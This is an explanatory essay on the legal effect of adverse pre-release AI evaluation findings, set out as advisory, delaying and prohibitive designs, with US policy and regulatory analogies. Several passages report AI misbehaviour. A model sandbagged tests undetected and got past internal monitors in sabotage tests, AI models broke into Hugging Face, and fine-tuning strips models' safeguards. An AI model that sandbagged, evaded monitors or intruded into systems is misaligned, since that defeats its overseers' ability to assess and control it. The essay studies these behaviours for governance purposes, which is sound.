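# What an adverse pre-release AI evaluation finding does in law: advisory, delaying and prohibitive designs

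## What is an adverse finding, and what legal effects can it have?

Before a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, its own staff or outside specialists usually test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. An adverse finding is an evaluator's conclusion, reached before release, that the model has such a dangerous capability or lacks adequate safeguards. Depending on the law, the developer may be free to release the model anyway or may have to wait, or an authority may forbid the release. The choice among these legal effects matters most when the developer plans to let anyone download the model itself, because no court or agency can take back a published model.

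### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the calculations that use them turn a user's question into a useful answer. Anyone with the list and enough computing hardware can run the model. Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Running it takes a lot of specialised hardware, but the file fits on one ordinary hard drive.

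Many of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers. Users send requests to the server, usually through a website or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests), and receive only the answers. The developer can check who the customers are, watch for misuse, block dangerous requests with filters, and withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model file and loses all of these controls.

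*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. It could stop offering the file, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

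Publishing a model's weights also removes most safeguards. Users can choose not to run a filter that operates alongside the model. Refusals trained into the model last longer, but fine-tuning (further training on a modest set of examples) can remove them, and Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have tuned for that purpose. They judge that enough tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make this onerous. Even fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets has eroded safety training by accident, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which stay on their developers' servers.

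What counts as a mitigation depends on the form of release. A better filter may be enough for a model that runs on a server. If the weights are published, the protection has to be built into them and survive tampering, and the techniques for that are immature. Casper and colleagues report that leaving dangerous material out of the training data has sharply reduced what some models know about biological threats, though one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. "Unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, is still at an early stage according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The other kind of mitigation is to change how the model is released, for example by giving a limited group access first and publishing the weights later, if at all.

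Releasing a model's weights can still be the right decision. Published weights let independent researchers examine a model without its maker's permission, and they spread power over the technology more widely. Withholding a model also achieves less if the weights of an equally capable rival are already online or soon will be. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, found that on narrow hacking tasks the best open-weight model of June 2026 performed about as well as a leading closed model from February 2026. But wrongly allowing a release is harder to correct than wrongly holding one, because an authority can lift a hold later but cannot recall published weights.

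### What an evaluator tests, and what a finding looks like

Dangerous-capability evaluations focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and evades their supervision.

Biology evaluations mainly measure "uplift", which is how much a person gains from the model beyond what textbooks and a search engine already provide. Evaluators give the model written problems, grade attack plans that experts make with its help, or run trials comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the last kind, in which novices with language models outperformed the internet-only group and, on some tasks, experts. The tasks were computer exercises, not laboratory work.

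Cyber evaluators ask the model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, or to attack a simulated company network. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, use a network that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In tests for loss of control, the evaluator often instructs the model to misbehave and then checks whether anyone would notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, under such instructions, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

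Testers often switch off a model's safeguards first, because they want to know everything the model can do, including what it would normally refuse. The non-profit SecureBio tested a model for OpenAI with the company's biological content filters off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With open-weight models, the evaluator has to go further and act as an attacker would. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before testing it. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

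A finding on biology from September 2026 shows what comes out at the end. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, measures the model against a threshold that the company calls CB-1. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. The evidence pointed in several directions:

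| Test | Result | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 counts as notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | 1 of 10 pathogens met every criterion | 10 of 10 for even "low concern" |
| Biology experts' rating of the model's help | Median of 2 | Scale of 0 to 4 |

Two chemistry experts thought the model as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold, added that nobody could say so with full confidence, and chose to treat it as having crossed. It also concluded that the model does not reach CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to design a novel weapon.

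An adverse finding is therefore usually a judgement on mixed evidence rather than a measurement. It is made against a threshold defined in words, and its reliability is open to dispute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reviews the model's November successor, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the successor had not reached CB-2 but wanted to know what score would have changed the answer.

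### The finding, the decision and the legal effect

People often fail to distinguish between the finding, the decision someone bases on it, and the legal effect, which is what the law requires or forbids because of the finding or the decision. "The model failed its safety test" can refer to any of the three.

Anthropic found that the model may help a novice towards a known weapon, but released it anyway. Fable 5.1 went to the general public behind filters, and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted users. OpenAI took a similar course two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announces the release, with stronger protections, of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. This level means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Because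 of the finding, OpenAI had already required safeguards even for its own staff's use of the model and paused work that did not comply. In both cases the developer made the decision under its own safety policy.

Those decisions do not carry over to open weights. Anthropic relied on real-time filters, access controls, a quick response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights, all of which depend on Anthropic keeping the weights. A developer with the same finding who planned to publish the weights would have almost none of these protections. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models as of November 2026.

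Kimi K3 received an adverse finding four days before its open-weight release. Moonshot put the model on its servers on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The capability results were fairly reassuring, since K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated network, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The adverse finding was that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The assessment contained no order or request to Moonshot, and the company released the weights on 27 July, as Willison noted that day.

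A finding can have no effect because it comes too late, even if the law gives it force. CAISI (2026) reported on 8 July that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, also allowed help with developing cyberattacks. The model's maker had already published the weights on 16 June, so even a law that turned such findings into automatic bans could not have prevented their release.

Governments have called restricting an open-weight release one of the strongest safeguards available, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds no clear procedure for restricting a release after a worrying result. A legal design either sets out that procedure or deliberately omits it.

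### Three designs

Under an advisory design, the developer may release the model despite the finding. One example is the US government's voluntary framework for testing hacking capabilities, reported in August (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Under a delaying design, the developer cannot release the model until a waiting period ends or someone shows that the danger has been mitigated. Under a prohibitive design, the finding, or an order based on it, bars the release.

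| Design | Who decides | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to hold back | As long as the developer likes | The developer's own decision |
| Delaying | The law sets the wait; an agency or other authority may judge the mitigation | The planned release | A fixed period, or until mitigation | The deadline, or proof of mitigation |
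| Prohibitive | An agency, minister or court, or the law itself | The release, and sometimes existing access as well | Until further decision | Withdrawal of the order, a successful challenge, or approval of a changed model |

The distinctions between advisory, delaying and prohibitive designs are less firm than they look in a table. They depend heavily on the default rule, which determines what happens if the authority has not decided by the deadline. If the default is release, an agency that misses the deadline loses its power to prevent it. If the default is no release and the law sets no deadline, a delay can last indefinitely and have nearly the same effect as a ban.

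### An invented case, and the legal terms it needs

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a new model in 30 days. An evaluator reports that the model materially helps a novice work towards a biological weapon. The developer disputes the report and wants to keep its publication date. Under an advisory design, it may publish on day 30 or earlier. Under a delaying design, it may miss that date while it works on a mitigation. Under a prohibitive design, an authority can order it not to publish at all, and the dispute is then about whether that order is justified.

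The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the deciding authority, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence falls short. If the evidence on whether the model gives a novice material help is evenly balanced, the developer can publish the weights only if the government bears the burden. The standard of proof is how sure the authority must be. "More likely than not" is a common standard in civil cases, and "clear and convincing evidence" is stricter. If the authority thinks it 60 per cent likely that the model gives a novice material help, the evidence meets the first standard but probably not the second.

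A developer may be able to challenge a decision against it through an administrative appeal, in which a more senior official or a tribunal within the administration reconsiders the decision and can often replace it. In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful, meaning whether the authority had the power it used, followed the required procedure and had adequate grounds. The court does not normally reassess how dangerous the model is.

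The standard of review is how closely the court examines the authority's decision and how far it defers to the authority. It differs from the standard of proof, which the authority applies when it first decides. A deferential court may uphold an order that the judges themselves would not have made.

A stay suspends an order while a challenge to it is pending. If the model runs on a server, the effect of a stay is temporary, because the developer can switch the model off again if it loses the challenge. In the invented case, a one-day stay gives the developer enough time to publish the weights. If the government later wins the lawsuit, it will have nothing it can enforce against the copies.

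## What does a finding change if it is only advisory?

Under an advisory design, the finding in the invented case matters only if it means worse consequences for the developer if it publishes, or gives the developer a reason to change its mind. A law can add to those consequences without forbidding anything, and most current American schemes for frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) work this way.

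### How a finding that binds nobody can change a decision

The mildest measure is a duty to answer in writing. Suppose the developer has ten days to state what it accepts in the report, what it will change and why it rejects the rest. An executive then has to sign the response. If the company thinks the novices did well only because the test tasks were too easy, it has to give the government that explanation in writing, and its own biologists will know what it said.

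If the law also requires publication, outside researchers can check both the finding and the developer's answer, and customers can ask about them. If the finding is that an open-weight model is unusually helpful with pathogens, however, would-be attackers also learn which model to download. The evaluator can leave out the details, but a heavily redacted report puts less pressure on the developer.

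Notice to the government is useful even if the developer ignores the finding. Agencies that hear of the finding before day 30 can warn DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more strictly or, after a finding about hacking, help get software patches out. They may also have powers under other laws, such as export controls.

Lawsuits come later, after someone has suffered harm. In an American negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A report dated before the release makes foreseeability much easier to show, and evidence that the company ignored a warning can support punitive damages. Causation is harder to prove, because the injured person would have to show that the attacker used this model, or an altered copy of it, and that a textbook or a rival model would not have served as well. A company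 that runs a model on its own servers may have logs of what the attacker asked, but a developer has no such logs after an open-weight release.

The threat of litigation is real, though its size is uncertain. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The claimants argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of doubt about which laws apply.

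A finding can cost the developer money sooner through contracts and insurance. A hospital group or government department may refuse to buy from a company with an unanswered finding. An insurer may charge more or exclude the risk, and a company that hides the report when it applies for cover may later be unable to claim on the policy. But people who download free model weights have no contract to cancel, so this pressure falls mainly on the developer's other business.

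An advisory finding has the most effect on a company whose reputation, assets and customers are within reach of the courts and agencies concerned. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days after the British and American testers criticised the model's safeguards. It had less to fear from American buyers and judges than OpenAI or Google would have.

### The executive order of June 2026 and the pledges that followed

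The main federal scheme rests on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under it, several agencies had to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models.

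The order provides for access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together for early access. News reports usually describe the period as coming before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days ahead is within the terms. The order sets no separate period before a public release, so the timing is unclear for a developer that publishes weights without any partner stage.

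The order attaches no consequence to an adverse finding. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the developer has no duty to reply. Section 3 expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licensing or preclearance of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. In the invented case, the order might not apply, because its coverage threshold concerns cyber capabilities. A model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

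The agencies finished the framework in August, and the White House kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the coverage threshold but not the framework. A White House official replied that the government does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft on 4 August. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still private on 10 September.

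An advisory finding loses most of its force when it is kept secret, because customers, insurers and injured people cannot use a report they do not know exists. Secrecy also affects developers unequally. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, complained that a framework shared only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories. A small team about to publish weights may not know whether the government would want to see them first.

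The scheme is also less voluntary than its text suggests. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose maker bypassed the voluntary route, and that companies now knew this (S&P Global, 2026). In June, the department had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. A developer that receives a bad result under the voluntary framework therefore risks an order under a different law. That threat probably explains more of the companies' cooperation than the framework does, though it belongs to a prohibitive design.

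On 29 September six companies signed a further set of promises with the president: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have controls that monitor its models in training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. This last duty comes closest to a consequence for an adverse finding, but it does not require the company to delay release until the problem is fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign.

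Each company has since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An audit may well finish after the model it concerns is public.

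### Compulsory tests with optional results

Two federal proposals would make testing compulsory but leave the release decision with the developer. One is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend mitigations, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

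The evaluation would also have a statutory deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. In the invented case, if CAISI had finished its hacking tests by the deadline but not the trial with novices, the developer could publish the weights before anyone knew whether there was an adverse finding.

OpenAI adds two sources of pressure. It opposes a "blanket" exemption from liability for severe harms, so courts could still award damages. It would also forbid federal agencies to use frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Read literally, this condition requires only that a system has been evaluated, so a model with a damning report would satisfy it, although an agency could read the report and buy a different system.

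In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) says the evaluation is where "mandatory" drifts towards "advisory". Khan thinks disclosure beforehand and liability afterwards can work for most risks but fail for catastrophes, because damages do not undo a biological attack and disclosure does not stop the release that the evaluator warned about. Khan also notes that the proposed reporting of safety incidents does not work for open-weight models, because it relies on the developer being able to monitor how a model is used.

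The other proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), looks much stricter. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system, and the bill expressly counts an open-source release as deployment. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

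The programme would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend containment and mitigation measures, but no clause makes release depend on a good report or on following the recommendations. A developer that cooperated fully could publish its weights the day after receiving a report of severe risks. A developer that refused to cooperate would be barred from publishing its model, even if the model were harmless.

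The bill leaves a gap between these cases. It requires the developer to "participate in the program" but does not define when participation is complete, and it gives the department no deadline for the report. The developer could argue that it has complied once it has handed over everything officials asked for. The department could reply that participation lasts until the tests are over, in which case a slow evaluation would delay the release indefinitely. The wording supports either reading, which is a serious defect in a law with fines of this size.

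Hawley's bill treats findings mainly as advice to Congress. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### What the states require after a bad result

OpenAI wants Congress to build on the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. Writing for the company in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) describes them as a move towards a common baseline. None of the three laws requires developers to submit a model to a government tester or bars release because of an adverse finding.

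California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use and how they use the results to decide whether to release a model. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law also covers open-weight models, which other people can copy and modify.

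SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The legal effect of a finding therefore depends on what the developer has promised. If the framework in the invented case promises never to publish the weights of a model that gives novices material help with biological weapons, publishing on day 30 would break the law. If it only commits the company to "take the results into account", the company can publish the weights along with a summary of the adverse finding. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

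New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators dropped an earlier ban on risky deployment, and the amended law resembles California's in requiring developers to publish frameworks and setting fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. These reporting duties rarely apply before release. California's definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, so a worrying score in a planned evaluation usually doesn't qualify.

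Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own framework, but perhaps months after the model's weights went online.

| Scheme | Must the developer accept outside testing? | Who learns of an adverse finding? | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | No | The government, and the developer "as appropriate" | None |
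| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, for the most capable models | The public, with the developer's response | None |
| S.2938 | Yes | The developer, and Congress through later recommendations | None, unless the developer refuses to take part |
| State laws | No, apart from audits in Illinois from 2028 | The public, in summary | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |

### How often people follow advice they can ignore

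The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other accidents, and recommends changes for regulators, companies and states to make. It cannot order them to make these changes. By its own count, recipients have acted favourably on more than 80 per cent of its recommendations since 1967. One reason may be that federal law requires the secretary of transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the Board sends the department, and to explain any refusal. The public can read the reply.

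This is encouraging for advisory designs, but the figure counts advice however late it was followed. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, the Board began to press for automatic systems that stop a train when the driver fails to. Congress made them compulsory in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. That advice still saves lives after a fifty-year delay, but advice about an open-weight release is useless on day 31.

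Federal law also keeps the Board's accident reports out of civil claims for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on causes instead of blame. OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, depends on liability to discipline developers. If courts admit CAISI's reports as evidence, developers will have a reason to contest every sentence in them and to volunteer less information.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, is a closer parallel because its advisers give their opinion before a product goes on sale. Committees of outside experts vote in public on many difficult applications. Daval, Kesselheim and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Health Forum* (2023), found that the agency's decisions matched 88 per cent of these votes from 2010 to 2021. For new drugs, the agency granted approval after 97 per cent of favourable votes and 33 per cent of unfavourable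 ones. The best-known case is the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020 none of the 11 advisers would accept the company's successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, but the FDA approved it seven months later.

The analogy to FDA advisory committees fails on the most important point, which is who receives the advice. The committees advise a regulator that earns nothing from drug sales, and a drug stays off the market until that regulator approves it. Under an advisory design for AI, the evaluator advises the company that wants to release the product. If a public agency sets aside a third of the negative advice it receives, a developer with a launch date could be expected to set aside more, though there are too few cases to measure this.

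### Should the developer decide?

One argument for the advisory design is that the evidence behind a finding may be inconclusive. Anthropic's finding on its September models rested on mixed test scores and divided expert opinion. An official who could turn such a finding into a ban would sometimes ban harmless models. Under an advisory design, a developer facing a mistaken finding would suffer some embarrassment and have to write a reply. Because the finding isn't binding, it is also harder to challenge in court, but the developer has less need to do so.

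The reply is that a developer that wrongly withholds its weights for a month loses only that month, while weights that are wrongly published can't be recalled. Doubt about the finding is therefore a good argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a short delay.

The advisory design also has advantages in speed and candour. A company can act on a finding the same day, without a hearing. It may also show an evaluator more, including versions without safeguards and the doubts of its own staff, if the evaluator cannot use them to stop the product. That candour is fragile, because Kessler's remark about tools gives every developer a reason to be guarded, whatever assurances the framework contains.

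Censorship is another concern, because model weights are information and many people do not want an official to decide who may publish it. Khan, who is otherwise critical of OpenAI's plan, grants that keeping a "single government censor" away from releases is a legitimate aim, but says that doing so means losing the only hard stop.

The objection to all this is the old rule that nobody should judge their own cause. The developer has spent heavily on the model, has rivals close behind, and gains from a release whose worst risks fall on other people. It also knows the model best, which makes its judgement valuable but hard for outsiders to check. Duball recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company did not heed them.

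Developers sometimes restrain themselves, as OpenAI did when it paused internal work with GPT-6 Astra that lacked the required safeguards. They have the most reason to delay a release when the flaw would also put customers off. For example, few people want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions. The biological finding in the invented case gives the developer less reason to delay, because almost no customer would notice the dangerous capability.

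Khan suggests a modest change to OpenAI's plan. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer should wait for a limited extension instead of automatically being allowed to release the model. The developer would still make the final decision, and the evaluator would have time to finish, but the design would no longer be advisory during the extension.

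## How does a finding delay release, and what ends the delay?

A waiting period ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has dealt with the danger. The developer may then release the model unless the authority has acted to stop it. The extension that Khan suggests for CAISI would be a delay of this kind. A hold, by contrast, lasts until the authority accepts that the developer has mitigated the danger.

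Either kind of delay starts when the authority receives a notice and a time limit begins to run, and the authority can usually ask for more information before it decides. In a hold, the developer then changes the model or the release plan, the evaluator tests again, and the authority lifts the hold or explains why it won't. American law has applied both kinds of delay to company mergers, new chemicals and drug trials for decades, so there is some record of how long they last.

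### Mergers: the government must sue before time runs out

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies that plan a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait. The wait avoids what Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* calls the "unscrambling" problem, which is that two companies are very hard to separate once they have combined their staff, factories and customer lists. Publishing an AI model's weights is even harder to reverse than a merger, because a court can at least order a merged company to sell a division.

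The first wait is 30 days, or 15 for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares (ComplexDiscovery). The agencies can end the wait early, according to the FTC, whose page *Merger Review* notes that the vast majority of deals go ahead after this first review. If an agency is worried, it issues a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after they have substantially complied, or 10 days for a cash tender offer or bankruptcy sale. If the agency doesn't go to court within that time to block the deal, the companies may close it, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) explains.

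Most of the added delay occurs during the second request. The law firm Daeryun Law estimates that compliance takes six months to a year for complex deals, so two 30-day waiting periods can turn into more than a year. The companies control much of that time, since the second period starts only when they have handed over the material. They sometimes give the agency extra time by withdrawing the notice and refiling it, which restarts the first 30 days, in the hope of settling the agency's concerns without a second request.

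### New chemicals: Congress reversed the default

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. From 1976 to 2016, the manufacturer could begin production if EPA took no action in that time. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* states that the notice did not have to include any minimum set of health and safety data. EPA could demand data as a condition of approval, according to the law-firm article *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, and it blocked or restricted some chemicals every year but let most through.

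In 2016 Congress kept the 90-day period but required EPA to make an affirmative finding on a chemical's safety before the chemical can reach the market, according to EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, a possible one, or too little information to judge, it must issue an order restricting or forbidding the chemical. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer can start at once. The review can last up to 180 days, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. If EPA misses the deadline, it may have to refund the manufacturer's fee (J. J. Keller's *Stages of review*), but the manufacturer still has to wait.

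Many reviews have run far past the deadline. In October 2016, EPA expected to give every new submission a final or interim determination within 90 days (EPA 2016). The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, later counted more than 90 per cent of active reviews past the 90-day mark and over 60 per cent of cases pending for more than a year (*Fixing the TSCA New Chemicals Program*). These figures exaggerate the typical wait because they cover only open cases and so leave out those that were resolved quickly. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, blames the industry for most of the delay and argues that the 2016 law put a finding on safety ahead of speed. Manufacturers can ask EPA to suspend the clock while they send more information, so it is often hard to tell who is responsible for a delay.

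### Drug trials: from a waiting period to a hold

A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the FDA. The application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", according to an FDA procedure for biological products. The hold is an order to delay a planned trial or suspend a running one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) describes officials' other comments on the company's plans as "solely advisory". The company therefore always knows whether it is reading advice or an order, and AI developers would benefit from the same clarity when an evaluator writes to them.

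The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days of imposing it. The company then sends a "complete response", which must address every deficiency in the hold letter. Only a complete response starts the agency's 30-day deadline to lift the hold or to keep it and give reasons, a limit that Congress put into statute in 1997 (Federal Register (1998)). The agency can also keep the hold because of new problems it finds in the response. The trial may resume only after the agency tells the company that it can.

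The 30-day limits apply to the agency's replies, but the company can take any amount of time to fix the problems, so a hold has no maximum length. If all the trials under an application stay on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and it may terminate the application after five years of inactivity. An application can therefore end without anyone deciding at the outset that the drug is too dangerous to test.

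### The default rule in the invented case

| Regime | First clock | What extends it | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 30 days | Second request, then 30 days after compliance | The deal may close |
| New chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | 90 days | Up to 90 more days | Production may start |
| New chemicals since 2016 | 90 days | Up to 90 more days, and suspensions | Production may not start |
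| Drug trials, before a hold | 30 days | A clinical hold | The trial may start |
| Drug trials, after a hold | 30 days from a complete response | An incomplete response or new problems | The hold continues |

Suppose the evaluator's report in the invented case reaches the authority on 1 March 2027, and the developer plans to publish the weights on 31 March. On 26 March the authority asks for the raw results of the trial with novices and a copy of the model without its safeguards, which stops the clock. The developer delivers everything on 15 April, and a second 30-day period ends on 15 May. That evening the authority's biologists are still working through the data, and the authority has made no decision.

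If the statute provides for release on expiry, the developer publishes the weights on 16 May. The biologists finish on 10 September and confirm that the model materially helps novices. By then, people have been downloading the weights for almost four months, and an order can reach only the copies that the developer and a few hosting sites control.

If the statute does not allow release when the period expires, the weights are still unpublished on 10 September, and the authority's decision has its full effect. But the biologists might equally conclude that the evaluator was wrong. A mistaken report and an understaffed office would then have delayed the developer more than five months past its planned date.

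The two versions are identical up to 15 May, including the evidence, the deadlines and the number of biologists, which is why the default rule matters more than the length of the review period. The default rule also affects how developers and officials behave before the deadline. If a model can be released once the deadline passes without a decision, the developer benefits when the authority is short of staff, and has little reason to volunteer data that might prompt a closer look. If the model can't be released without a decision, the developer wants to send a complete file early, but officials can avoid an awkward decision by never making it. The developer's main remedy then is to sue the agency over its inaction.

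The FDA's combination looks like the best fit for open weights. If testing turns up nothing by the deadline, the developer may publish, so harmless models don't pile up in a queue as new chemicals have. After an adverse finding, the developer can no longer publish just because the evaluator hasn't responded. But an overworked evaluator might fail to find a problem before the deadline, so the first period has to be long enough for real tests.

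### How long the tests take

CAISI took 22 days from the release of GLM-5.2 to complete its assessment (CAISI). Its assessment of the successor, GLM-5.3, appeared 20 days after the weights did. The preliminary British and American report on Kimi K3 took a week from the day the model became available on Moonshot's servers. Thirty days therefore seems enough for a first round of hacking tests, at least for an evaluator that can start on the first day.

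A trial with novices takes longer, because the evaluator has to recruit people and give them time to work. To retest an open-weight model, the evaluator has to rerun the old questions and also try to undo the new safeguard, and Casper and colleagues report that no standard procedure exists for this. A safeguard that withstands some attacks can fail against others, and testing every combination is impractical. The US government ended its suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days in June 2026, but those models ran on the company's servers, where new protections could still be added.

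### What two weeks did for GLM-5.3

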